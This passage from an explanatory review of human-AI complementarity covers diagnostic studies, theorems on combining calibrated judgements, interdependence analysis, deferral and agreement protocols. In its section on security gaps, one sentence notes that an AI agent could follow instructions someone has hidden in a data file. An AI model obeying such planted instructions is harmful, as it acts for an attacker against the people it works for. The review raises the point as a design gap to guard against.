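| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.77 |

In the top four studies, which had a stronger AI and no synergy, algorithmic correction held but human correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". A strong AI leaves only a few errors to correct, which they call "broken leg" cases. The term comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who pointed out that a formula may predict someone's habits well but fail to account for the leg he broke this morning. If the person working with the AI cannot pick out those cases, the combination performs worse than the AI alone. The researchers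 suggest that people come to rely too much on a strong AI and stop correcting it.

In the four unsuccessful studies, clinicians fell short mainly because they refused good advice from the AI, not because they accepted bad advice. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer at least 85% of the time. In the knee study, the AI was right and the clinician wrong 284 times, and the clinician switched in only 46 of those cases. If clinicians had accepted about a third of those corrections instead of a sixth, and otherwise behaved the same, they would have slightly outperformed the AI. The nephrologists in the trial by Bentegeac and colleagues also fell short mainly because they refused good advice.

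One remedy Campagner and colleagues recommend is making people slow down and commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This may protect their corrections where they would otherwise copy the AI, as the raters in the study by Shi and colleagues seem to have done. But the clinicians had already committed to an answer, and encouraging them to trust themselves more would probably have made their results worse. A designer needs to know both p and q before deciding whether to encourage people to rely more on themselves or on the AI.

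The ulcerative colitis study shows how much synergy depends on which party is stronger. Clinicians there refused good advice about as often as in the inflammation study, with q at 0.34 in both, yet they achieved a small synergy. Because the clinicians were stronger than the AI, the final decision had to beat their own first answers, and a modest number of accepted corrections was enough.

These studies are too few to show what values of p and q are typical, but they suggest that the values in the worked example are optimistic. The ratio p / (1 − q) was below 1.5 in five of the seven, and reached 3 only for the spinal X-rays.

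### Why confidence cannot guarantee a gain

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that settling disagreements by following the more confident party, or by any similar rule, is not safe in general, even when both parties' confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The right answer is yes or no, and performance is the share of right answers.
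- Each party gives a calibrated probability. Among the cases to which it gives an 80% chance of "yes", the answer is "yes" in exactly 80%.
- A fixed rule turns the probabilities into an answer. It involves no chance, and it uses no other information about the case.
- The rule has to work in every possible situation that fits these conditions, without knowing which one it is in.

Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the *least* accurate party, which is a much lower standard than synergy. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same party, with two exceptions. It may follow another party when that party is completely certain, at exactly 0% or 100%, and it may give a fixed answer when its chosen party is at exactly 50%.

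An invented example, modeled on the cases in the proof, shows what goes wrong. Eleven patients may have an illness, and the rule is to follow the more confident party.

| Patients | Truth | Human's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Healthy | 80% | 33% | Follows human, wrong |
| 8 | Ill | 80% | 100% | Follows AI, right |
| 1 | Ill | 100% | 33% | Follows human, right |

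Both parties are calibrated. The human gives ten patients an 80% chance of being ill, and eight of them are. The AI gives three patients a 33% chance, and one of them is ill. The human makes two errors, the AI makes one, and the rule makes two. If we add eleven more patients with the roles exchanged, the human and the AI each make three errors in total, and the rule makes four. Averaging the two probabilities produces the same four errors.

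The human's 80% is accurate on average, but not for the patients the AI rates as probably healthy. None of the patients whom the human puts at 80% and the AI at 33% are ill. Each party knows how reliable it is overall, but not how reliable it is *given the other's estimate*. This problem doesn't arise when a calibrated party is completely certain, because it is then right whatever the other's estimate.

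The theorem of Peng and colleagues rules out only a guarantee of synergy based on each party's calibration alone. Synergy may still be common, and a rule that fails in one situation may do very well in another. Peng and colleagues describe two ways to obtain a guarantee. If the parties' errors are independent, as in a classic result about majority votes in juries, combining their answers can help reliably, though nobody can ensure that a human and an AI err independently. The other way is to collect data on how both parties perform on the same cases and learn from it when to trust each, as many deferral systems do. A more modest arrangement puts one party in charge and lets the other overrule only obvious mistakes.

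The theorem's other assumptions also limit where it applies. If the score is squared error instead of the number of right answers, averaging the two parties' probabilities never does worse than the worse party. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two possible answers. A person who examines the patient, instead of just comparing two probabilities, uses information that the theorem excludes. Campagner and colleagues describe the result as applying to rules that use only the parties' overall accuracy, but it also covers rules that use a new probability from each party in every case.

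### How correlated errors limit the gain

In the case table, overlap is a count of shared failures. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) treat it as a correlation in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* and work out how much a statistically ideal combination could gain. In their model, each judge has a hidden score for every possible label of a picture. The true label tends to score higher, but the scores are noisy, and the two judges' noise may be correlated. The model combines the person's label and confidence with the AI's scores to estimate the true label.

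If a is the average advantage that the true label has in a judge's score, and σ is the spread of the noise, then a/σ is the strength of that judge's signal. For two equally good judges whose noise has correlation ρ, the formula simplifies to

strength of the pair = (a/σ) × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

When two judges' noise is uncorrelated, their combined signal is 41% stronger than either judge's alone. The gain falls to 20% at a correlation of 0.4, 8% at 0.7, and zero at 1.

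Steyvers and colleagues estimated these correlations from 28,997 classifications by 145 people and the output of five image-recognition networks, on 4,800 noise-distorted pictures. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person was therefore a more useful second judge for a network than another network of similar quality.

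Newer data show the same pattern as these old networks. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between human raters and a language model, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. These figures describe right and wrong answers, not hidden scores, so the match at about 0.4 may be a coincidence. A perfect selector got 78.1–79.1% of the test questions right when choosing between a human and a model, and 74.9% when choosing between the two models.

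The judges' relative accuracy matters as well as the correlation between their errors. Across 320 comparisons, Steyvers and colleagues found a gain only when the person and the network performed at fairly similar levels, as their theory predicts. If human and machine errors were uncorrelated, the range of performance differences that allows a gain would be wider, but still limited. Their test is stricter than the one for synergy because the mixed pair has to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of networks, so ordinary synergy should be possible over a wider range.

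Their calculation also assumes an ideal combiner. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers a person who misuses AI advice to some extent, and again finds a limited range of AI capability in which the two together do better than either alone. Above that range, using the AI alone gives better results. When the person's information overlaps heavily with the AI's, the range also has a lower limit, because misusing a weak AI's advice hurts more than the advice helps. As the overlap grows, the range narrows and eventually disappears.

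Confidence ratings helped in the picture experiment, although they guarantee nothing in general. On the most distorted pictures, combining only the two chosen labels gave the right answer 63.6% of the time. Adding the person's rating of "low", "medium" or "high" raised this to 68.6%. Adding the network's scores and a record of which labels each party tended to confuse raised it to 74.8%. The combining model had learned how the two parties' judgements are related from their judgements of pictures with known answers, which is the kind of joint data that Peng and colleagues say a guarantee requires.

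People often have no such data when they start using an AI in a new field. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when someone who doesn't know how accurate the AI is can still be sure of benefiting from it. In their basic model, each party's estimate is the truth plus noise. If the AI's quality is known, any information it adds to the person's own is useful. If its quality is unknown, the person can be sure of a gain when the AI's estimates follow the truth to at least some minimum degree and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, a stronger correlation means that the AI's minimum quality has to be higher or the person's own estimate has to be worse. Because the comparison is with the person alone, these are conditions for guaranteed augmentation, not synergy.

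Byun and Wilder tested forecasts from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and found positive correlation in both of their data sets. It was 0.96 on questions about future events, which leaves almost nothing to correct, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. They tried prompts designed to make the models err differently, but the correlation turned negative in only one of 12 attempts. That prompt, which asked for contrarian reasoning about the experiments, raised the squared error of the AI's own forecasts from 0.0285 to 0.0351. It still slightly lowered the error of the combined human and AI forecasts, from 0.0051 to 0.0049, compared with 0.0052 for the human forecasts alone. This shows with real forecasts that a less accurate AI can improve a combined forecast more than a more accurate one.

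### What yes-or-no cases leave out

The worked example assumes that the final answer is always one of the parties' two initial answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* distinguishes this kind of selection from interaction in which the parties exchange information and may reach a new answer. When forecasters average two figures, the result usually matches neither. When more than two diagnoses are possible, a doctor and an AI that disagree may both switch to a third.

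For tasks like these, the calculation needs two more terms: s, the share of "both wrong" cases that the pair corrects, and t, the share of "both right" cases that it spoils. In the example with overlapping errors, there were 120 cases that both parties got wrong, and selection gained the pair only 2 cases over the AI alone. Correcting a tenth of those 120 would add 12, but spoiling just 1% of the 770 that both got right would lose about 8. Discussion can therefore help most when the parties fail on the same cases, which is where selection helps least, but only if it spoils very few of the answers they both had right.

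In the colorectal study, clinicians turned 18% of the shared wrong answers into right ones and 2.6% of the shared right answers into wrong ones. Shared right answers were far more common, so the net gain was only 72 cases out of more than 10,000. There were only two possible answers, so any clinician who abandoned a shared wrong answer switched to the right one. Some of these corrections may therefore reflect doubt about the first answer rather than new insight into the case.

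Counting right answers also leaves out the effort of getting them. The pair with overlapping errors has to settle 110 disagreements to get 2 more right answers, after the person has worked through all 1,000 cases. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* recommends aiming for "efficient complementarity", a gain that is worth the extra time, attention and training.

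In open-ended work, such as planning a treatment or designing a part, the table can leave out the main source of a gain. A doctor may know that the patient cannot swallow tablets, and an AI may know of a drug that comes as a patch. Working separately, each produces a poor plan, and the table counts the case as one both got wrong. Even a perfect selector could only choose between two poor plans. Together they could find a good plan, but only if the doctor mentions the problem or the AI asks. In such work, the scores matter less than what each party knows or can do that the other needs.

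## Mapping who needs what from whom

Interdependence Analysis is a method for working out, task by task, what a person and a machine could each do and how each could help the other. It produces a colour-coded table that a designer can start before building anything and revise as the system changes. Johnson and colleagues introduced the table in 2014 as part of coactive design, an approach to building robots that makes interdependence the designer's main concern. Johnson, Vignati and Duran developed the method further in *Understanding Human-Autonomy Teaming through Interdependence Analysis*.

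### The objection to dividing up the tasks

Designers of automated systems have traditionally used function allocation, breaking a job into tasks and assigning each one to a person or a machine. Johnson and colleagues object that the best party for a task can change from one situation to the next. Some later systems reassign tasks during the work, but their designers must decide what to reassign and when, and struggle to predict how each change will affect everything else.

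Allocation also leaves out what has to pass between tasks. Suppose an AI drafts a letter to a patient and a doctor signs it. A list of tasks and owners does not record that the doctor needs to see which facts came from the patient's file, or that the AI needs to be told that the patient has moved. Johnson and colleagues quote an old observation from organisation theory that taking the assignment problem literally makes coordination problems disappear.

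This is why they define interdependence in terms of relationships instead of tasks. The two sides of each relationship have to fit. A person who could answer a robot's questions, for example, can't help a robot that cannot ask them. A locomotive and a cargo car likewise need couplings that fit. The locomotive provides power and the car provides space, but a train needs both only if it has cargo to deliver.

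### Filling in the table

The designer first describes the activity without naming who does it. Each row lists a subtask and a capacity it requires, such as the ability to sense, know, decide or do something. To pick up a hose, for example, somebody has to recognise the hose, walk up to it, position a hand and check the grip. A row that began "the robot recognises the hose" would already have ruled out anyone else recognising it.

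*Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), which turns such descriptions into software, keeps the same separation. Its "joint activity graph" records the subtasks, how their results combine and which outputs feed into other subtasks, but deliberately leaves out the team. The software handles who takes part and who does what while the work is under way. This follows a principle from Johnson, Vignati and Duran's paper that designers should treat all work as joint work, with a single agent working alone as the simplest case.

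The next step is to list the role alternatives. Each has one performer, who does the work, and one or more supporters. With one person and one machine, there are two alternatives, since either can perform while the other supports. Designers can easily overlook the one in which the machine supports the person, because they usually start from what the machine cannot do. But people have limits too. For example, a robot may find the shortest route much faster than its operator.

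The designer then rates each party in each role. The same four colours have different meanings for performers and supporters.

| Colour | As performer | As supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Provides something the performer must have |
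| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Green is the best rating for a performer, but a supporter rated green only saves time or effort, while one rated orange is essential to the work. Ratings also depend on the circumstances, because capacity includes resources such as time and battery power. For example, a robot that takes a minute to fetch a drink lacks the capacity to fetch one in 30 seconds.

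Each row shows the kind of interdependence between performer and supporter. An orange performer beside an orange supporter means hard interdependence. A yellow or green supporter means soft interdependence, which the designer may not think worth building. If the supporter is red, the performer has to work alone. That alternative will not work if the performer is orange or red.

For every relationship that the designer decides to support, the last columns of the analysis set out three kinds of requirement:

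- Observability: each party can see what it needs to know about the other's status and about the other's knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability: each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on them when planning its own.
- Directability: each party can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

Designers should aim for enough of each, because too much information can cause as much trouble as too little. According to *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), current guidelines for AI products similarly recommend that a system tell users what it can do and how reliable it is, explain its actions and show people how to redirect it.

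### The robot and the obstacle

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the steps with Fong's robot, which asked its operator questions as it drove. The robot could steer around obstacles by itself but could not always judge whether one was passable, so it is coded yellow as the performer of that judgement. A person who looks at the obstacle can make the judgement more reliable, so the supporter is also coded yellow, and the interdependence is soft.

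If the designer chooses to support this relationship, the system needs observability, because the person has to see the obstacle to judge it, and directability, because the person's judgement has to change what the robot does. It also needs predictability, so that the person can count on the robot to ask before it drives on. Otherwise they would have to watch the robot all the time, which would take about as much attention as driving it.

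Fong's solution was a handheld computer. Whenever the robot was unsure about an obstacle, the screen showed the person a picture of it with a yes-or-no question, and the answer determined what the robot did next. Other devices could meet the same requirements, but a live video feed alone would not, because it would let the person see the obstacle but give them no way to act on it.

The requirements change with the roles. If the person drives and the robot supports, the robot has to detect where the person is steering, and its warnings have to reach the person in time.

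The solution also relies on the robot detecting when it is uncertain. If it confidently mistakes a ditch for a shadow, it won't request help. To guard against that error, a designer needs to add another row for noticing when the robot's judgement is wrong, and decide who could perform that task.

### A data analysis by a researcher and an AI agent

The method works equally well without a robot. Suppose a hospital researcher wants to know whether text reminders have reduced missed appointments. She works with an AI agent, a language model that can open files and run code by itself.

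| What the work requires | Agent performs | Researcher supports | Researcher performs | Agent supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know what each code in the records means | Orange | Orange | Green | Red |
| Choose which patients to compare | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Write and run the code | Green | Red | Green | Green |
| Spot errors in the result | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
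| Approve the report for release | Red | Red | Green | Red |

The agent can guess most of the codes from the column names. It cannot work out that reception staff enter a 9 when the clinic cancels, because nobody has written this down. This is hard interdependence, since without the researcher the agent would count those appointments as missed.

Choosing whom to compare involves soft interdependence in both directions, because the agent and the researcher could each catch the other's mistake. The agent might compare patients who received reminders with patients who have no phone number on file, though the two groups may differ in many other ways. The researcher might forget that the reminders started just before a holiday.

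In the last row, the hospital's rules allow only staff to approve a report, so the agent lacks the authority to release even a perfect one. Johnson and colleagues count rules and permissions, as well as missing abilities, among the reasons for a relationship.

The first row's requirements closely match the robot's. The researcher needs to see the unexplained code with a few of the records that contain it. She must be able to rely on the agent to stop and ask instead of guessing. Her answer has to change how the agent counts those records, including in any tables it has already made.

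When the researcher performs the error check and the agent supports her, some of the requirements fall on her. The agent needs access to her code and the original records because it can find few errors from a final percentage alone. It also needs to know what she meant to calculate. Its warning has to reach her before she sends the report, in a form she won't dismiss along with a dozen trivial ones.

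### Workflows and single points of failure

Johnson, Vignati and Duran also use the table to trace the possible workflows, or the different routes the team could take from the first row to the last. In each row of the example, either party might work alone or with the other's help, except where the colours rule an option out. That leaves two options in the first row, four in the second, three in the third, four in the fourth and one in the last. Multiplying them gives 96 workflows.

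All 96 workflows need the researcher. Only she knows the codes and only she can approve the report, so the agent's dependence on her is hard, and the work stops if she falls ill. One of the workflows does not need the agent. She could do everything herself, although more slowly and with more risk of error, so her dependence on the agent is soft.

A deadline could change this. If the report is due tomorrow and she would need a week to write the code, she no longer has the capacity to do it alone. Her rating as performer in the third row turns orange, and so does the agent's as supporter. Each then has a hard dependence on the other, although neither has gained or lost any skill.

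Tracing workflows helps a designer decide where to put effort. Johnson and colleagues used the table to design their entry to a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which operators remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The connection delay was at least half a second, so the operator could do little to help the robot keep its balance. This left only one workable option for walking, and the team worked hard to make it reliable. The operator could easily recognise a hose, so the team did not try to automate that task.

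Either the robot or the operator could position the hand, but neither was fully reliable, and the team supported both. The team also kept more than one way for the operator to move the arm. In the hose task, operators gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. For the other 1%, they set the joints directly. This was more laborious, but three of the five runs would have failed without it. A designer who looked only at frequency of use would probably have removed direct joint control.

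### When a better model arrives

Suppose the hospital switches to a new model that spots errors reliably enough for this kind of report. In the fourth row, the agent's rating as performer changes from yellow to green, and the researcher's rating as supporter changes from yellow to red because her check no longer adds anything. The agent therefore depends on her less. The other half of the row stays the same. She is still a yellow performer whom the agent can make more reliable, so she depends on the agent as much as before.

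The number of useful workflows falls from 96 to 72, even though the report is more likely to be right. More routes make a system more robust only if they protect against something that could go wrong.

The new model leaves the agent's hard dependencies in place. The agent still lacks the authority to approve the report, and it may be no better at guessing what reception staff mean by a 9. But somebody could remove the second dependency in an afternoon by writing down what the codes mean, and the agent would then turn green in the first row without any improvement in the model. People's special knowledge may not keep them necessary if a colleague could write much of it down.

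If that happens and the researcher also stops checking for errors, the agent will need only her approval. She may then sign reports she has not examined, like the pharmacist with the compulsory signature. The last row of the table would look the same as before.

A change in one cell can also alter others. A researcher who no longer looks for errors sees less of the data and may become worse at choosing whom to compare. Johnson and colleagues cite the "substitution myth", the mistaken belief that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. They therefore ask designers to reassess the whole system after each change.

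Their own team had to do this in the DARPA contest. To automate grasping the hose, they recorded a successful series of movements and had the robot replay it. The robot could not verify its own grip, and the automatic replay gave the operator no chance to verify it either. After many failures, the team let the operator step through the script and see each movement in advance. Any failure still meant starting again with a new script, so they also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. The team used 50 scripts during the contest's five hose runs. Half ran without intervention and eight failed, but the team recovered from all eight.

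### Where the method goes wrong

The ratings are judgements, and the colours are coarse. A performer who is right 99% of the time and one who is right 60% of the time are both yellow. Designers also differ in how they use the colours. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023), which analyses how a robot and its operator open a door, uses a single scale from "sufficient" to "not functional" to find the weak parts of the system. Designers can reduce the guesswork by testing each party on a sample of real cases, and should at least record the reason for each rating.

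Even accurate ratings may not show whether help will work, because the colours do not indicate whether two yellow performers fail on the same cases. If the agent and the researcher both overlook the holiday, pairing them will not bring the gain in reliability that their two yellow cells suggest. Designers therefore need counts of shared and separate errors as well as the table.

Large teams make the table unwieldy. Each member needs one column as performer and one for each teammate they could support, so a team of n has n² columns. Two members need four columns, and ten need 100. Johnson and colleagues allow columns for roles instead of individuals, which helps if the people or agents in a role are interchangeable.

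The table also treats each row separately, although one party may have to help in several places at once. *Interdependence design principles in practice* gives the example of a person who could help either of two others carry something, but not both at the same time. Similarly, a researcher who supervises twenty agents might be able to support any one of them but be unable to answer six at once.

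Security is another gap. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) criticises coactive design for not considering robustness and security. In the hospital example, an agent that takes direction easily from the researcher might also follow instructions somebody has hidden in a data file. The designer needs to ask who else could direct the agent, but the table does not prompt this question.

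Some designers return to allocating tasks but still call it interdependence analysis. *Generalized Behavior Framework for Mobile Robots Teaming With Humans in Harsh Environments* describes an "interdependence analysis" step in which the robot compares its skills with each subtask and scores every possible assignment. The framework aims for a mixture of joint and independent work, but a score for who should do a subtask doesn't show what the other party could contribute to it.

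Finally, a dependency can exist without being worth supporting. Every question the agent asks takes some of the researcher's time, and a check that catches one trivial error a year takes more time than it saves. The colours show where help is possible, but the designer has to estimate separately how much that help would improve the result and how much time and effort it would take.

### Evidence for the method

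The main evidence comes from robotics contests. In the DARPA contest, Johnson and colleagues' team scored 52 of a possible 60 points, and the second-placed team scored 39. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, which fits the claim that the winners' advantage lay in recovering from problems. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team came first or second in all three phases of the wider competition. Robotics researchers still use the approach, and *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) bases its operator interfaces on it.

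These results show that skilled engineers can build good systems with the method, but the teams differed in many other ways, including their software and experience. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the method. A proper test would give similar design teams the same problem, have only some of them use the table, and compare the resulting systems. No published test of this kind seems to exist.

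*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022) tested the effects of interdependence. In a simulated rescue, 72 participants each worked with a virtual robot to find eight victims and deliver them in a set order. In the low-interdependence version, the participant and the robot each had four victims and a separate place to deliver them. In the high-interdependence version, they shared all eight. The researchers also stopped the robot from carrying critically injured adults or telling injured boys from injured girls, so it needed the participant's help.

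With high interdependence, the teams performed worse and participants trusted the robot less. Participants' average workload rating rose from 34.5 to 39.4 out of 100. The task also became harder, so interdependence may not have caused all of the decline. Verhagen and colleagues also mention other studies in which higher interdependence was associated with better performance. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of creating dependencies by taking abilities away from one party.

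The experiment also gives some support to the emphasis on observability. The researchers paused the task and asked participants what the robot was doing, where it was and what it had found. Each extra percentage point of correct answers was associated with a 0.27-point rise in team performance under high interdependence, but only a 0.10-point rise under low interdependence. This is a correlation, and better players may have been better at both the questions and the task. When the researchers varied how much the robot told participants about its actions and reasons, participants trusted a more communicative robot more than a nearly silent one, but the researchers report no significant effect on team performance.

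## Dividing the work and combining the results

A designer who knows where each party could help the other still has to decide who acts first, what passes between them and whose answer to use when they disagree. The options are to split a task into parts, hand over whole cases, merge separate judgements, let the parties exchange estimates until they agree, or have one party check what the other proposes. The choice can determine whether there is any gain. In the stock-ordering game, for example, synergy disappeared when the language model, rather than the players, placed the orders.

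### Splitting a task into parts

To split a task, the designer tests the human and the AI on each part, gives the part to whichever does it better, and combines the results. Settling an insurance claim, for example, means judging the damage from photographs and then working out what the policy pays. A claim counts as correctly settled only if both parts are correct. The figures in this example are invented.

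| | Damage | Payment | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjuster alone | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
| AI alone | 75% | 90% | 67.5% |
| Adjuster judges the damage, AI works out the payment | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |

The last column multiplies the other two, which assumes that errors in the two parts are unrelated. The adjuster and the AI are almost equally good at the whole job, but synergy is 18 points because each is better at a different part. If the AI were better at both parts, splitting the task would lower accuracy, though it might still suit an insurer that had to involve a person.

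This work is sequential, since the AI cannot calculate a payment until the adjuster has described the damage. The handover is the weak point because essential details can be lost there. For example, a policy may cover a burst pipe but exclude a slow leak, while the adjuster's form may have room only for "water damage". If one claim in five comes out wrong because of such a loss, accuracy falls to about 68%, barely above the AI alone. Splitting the task also means nobody looks at the damage twice, so a mistake in assessing it carries through to the payment.

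### Deferral

In most deferral systems, an AI decides the easy cases and a component called a rejector picks out those that should go to a person. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, a 2026 paper on deferral, counts the person's errors separately from c, the cost of consulting them. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the best rule for a given person and AI is

defer if P(person right | x) − c > P(AI right | x)

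Here x is everything the system can observe about the case. A c of 0.05 means that one consultation counts as much as a twentieth of an error.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays of three kinds and sets c at 0.05.

| X-rays | Number | AI right | Radiologist right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 700 | 95% | 88% | AI |
| With metal implants | 200 | 60% | 80% | Radiologist |
| Blurred | 100 | 60% | 63% | AI |

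The AI alone gets 845 images right and the radiologist alone gets 839. With deferral, they get 885 right, and she reads only 200 images. She is also slightly better than the AI on the blurred images, but if those were sent to her too, she would have to read 100 more images to add only 3 right answers.

The whole gain depends on sending her the right 200 images. If the system picked 200 at random, the total would be about 844, slightly worse than the AI alone. Implants are easy to see on an X-ray, but an expert's advantage often comes from something less visible. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rejector's estimates must be fine-grained enough to identify where each party is better, and that this gets harder as the person's expertise grows. It becomes impossible when the person relies on information that the system cannot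 observe. A radiologist who has heard from a colleague that the patient fell last week may be the better judge of that image, but nothing in x would lead the system to send it to her.

Deferral creates an unusual kind of dependence. The AI relies on the radiologist for the cases it passes on, and she relies on it to choose them well, but they never work on the same image. She gets no help with the 200 difficult images, and nobody checks the AI's readings of the other 800.

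Learning a good deferral rule can also be computationally difficult. Designers often want to train the AI and the rejector together, so that the AI can concentrate on the cases it will keep. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) examines this problem when both are halfspaces, simple rules that compare a weighted sum of a case's features with a threshold. It proves that finding a good pair is computationally hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every data set, and that existing training methods fail in this setting. It also offers an exact search and a new approximate training method, both of which outperformed earlier approximate methods in tests. Campagner and colleagues cite De Toni and colleagues as showing that achieving complementarity through deferral is computationally infeasible in general.

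The same difficulty arises when people have to learn when to defer to an AI. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) tries to teach this with a few well-chosen examples. Choosing the best set is hard in a generalised version of the problem, but picking the most useful example at each step is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible value.

These results describe the worst case, so a hospital may still be able to find a good rule for its own X-rays. If the AI is already built and will not change, the best rule is the comparison above. In practice, the hospital then has to estimate the two probabilities from past cases that both the AI and the radiologist have judged.

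### Merging separate judgements

Both parties can also judge every case without seeing each other's answers, and a fixed rule then produces the final answer. The work is pooled, so neither party needs anything from the other. Combining their answers helps only if they make different errors and the rule can exploit the difference. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that calibrated probabilities alone cannot guarantee a gain in general.

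Even a very simple rule for combining results can be more accurate than either party alone on one task and less accurate on another. Campagner and colleagues compare "diagnostic skepticism", which reports an illness only if both parties do, with "diagnostic alertness", which reports it if either does. Suppose a doctor and an AI each detect 80% of ill patients and correctly clear 90% of healthy ones, with independent errors. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, each party alone diagnoses 890 correctly, compared with 955 under skepticism and 825 under alertness. If 600 are ill, the figures are 840 for each party alone, 780 under skepticism and 900 under alertness.

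Skepticism is the most accurate rule, but it may still be the wrong one to use. It misses 36 of the 100 ill patients, while the doctor alone would miss 20. It is accurate overall because it removes most of the false alarms among the 900 healthy patients. Alertness might be better for a screening programme whose priority is to avoid missing illness, despite its lower accuracy.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases, which physicians and five language models diagnosed separately. The physicians provided 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses. Software matched different names for the same diagnosis, then merged the physicians' and models' lists. Merging produced synergy, as groups that mixed physicians and models were more accurate than physicians or models alone or in groups of their own kind.

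The comparison with groups of models matters most because it suggests the physicians contributed something another model would not have. The models as a group outperformed 85% of the physicians on average, but when the models missed a diagnosis, physicians often identified it. The evidence is limited because the cases were written summaries instead of patients and the models are now old. Asking several physicians about every case is expensive, so the method would suit difficult cases better than routine ones.

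In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested merging as a form of "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people supervise systems that may outperform them. They studied fact-checking, in which raters judge whether statements produced by an AI are true. Developers use such ratings to train and test models, but the ratings become unreliable when the statements are too hard for people to check. The researchers combined human ratings with those of an AI rater according to how confident the AI rater was, and the combination was more accurate than either set of ratings alone. This method is close to deferral, except that the human and AI raters rate the items separately.

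Later work on a wider range of tasks has not found such gains. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgements added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. The AI was wrong and the humans were right on 8.9% of items, so the method captured less than a twentieth of the possible gain. The confidence rules that Shi and colleagues tried on AI safety questions did slightly worse than the better party alone. Fact-checking may be a favourable task, and designers working on other tasks should expect little from confidence-based merging until a test shows a gain.

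Combining predictions can also lose information about uncertainty. Nalisnick and colleagues show that existing methods do not preserve the human's degree of calibration. A combined estimate of 80% may therefore be less reliable than the human's own 80%, so anyone who acts on combined probabilities should check them against outcomes again.

### Exchanging estimates until the parties agree

A merging rule uses each party's judgement only once. If a doctor and a model could respond to each other, each might learn from the other's answer. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) design such conversations and prove what they achieve.

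For each patient, the model first estimates the chance of infection, such as 30%. The doctor replies with her own estimate, which can take the model's into account, then the model revises its estimate, and so on. They exchange only these numbers, so the doctor doesn't have to describe how the patient reacted to touch, and the model doesn't have to explain its data. They stop when their estimates differ by no more than a chosen amount, ε. Both then learn whether the patient had an infection, and they move on to the next patient.

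The main assumption is "conversation calibration". Among all the patients for whom the model has just estimated a 30% chance of infection and the doctor replies with 60%, her reply is calibrated if 60% have an infection. The same must hold for every pair of numbers, in every round, and for the model's estimates as well as the doctor's. This is much weaker than the assumption in Robert Aumann's classic agreement theorem that both parties are perfect reasoners with the same starting beliefs.

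Calibration is enough to make each reply an improvement. Measured by squared error, which is the average of (estimate − outcome)², the gain from one reply is

error before − error after = average of (new estimate − previous estimate)²

In the example, the model's 30% has a squared error of 0.33, the doctor's 60% has one of 0.24, and the difference of 0.09 is 0.3². As long as the parties often disagree by more than ε, their error keeps falling by a minimum amount per round. It cannot fall below zero, so large disagreements have to end. Collina and colleagues prove that over a long enough run of cases, the parties agree to within ε on all but a share δ of them in at most

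1 / (ε²δ) rounds

When the two parties agree, their final estimates have a lower squared error than either party's first estimates, and longer conversations bring larger improvements. This counts as synergy on this measure if the first estimates are what each party would have produced alone.

The bound on the number of rounds is loose. For agreement within 10 percentage points on 90% of cases, it is 1,000 rounds, too many for a doctor to complete in practice. Real conversations may be much shorter, but the theorem does not guarantee this. When the parties exchange recommended actions, such as which treatment to give, instead of probabilities, the bound is 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds with the same numbers. Agreement then means that each party considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own, with ε measuring the difference in value.

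The designer can make the model meet the calibration assumption, but can't make the doctor meet it. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for making any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever its partner is. But if the doctor gives in too easily or refuses to change her mind, her replies will be biased and the guarantee will no longer hold.

People may also agree without sharing useful information. Suppose two people each see one of two tossed coins and have to say whether the coins match. Each thinks the chance is 50%, so they agree at once and stop. If they told each other what they had seen, they would know the answer for certain.

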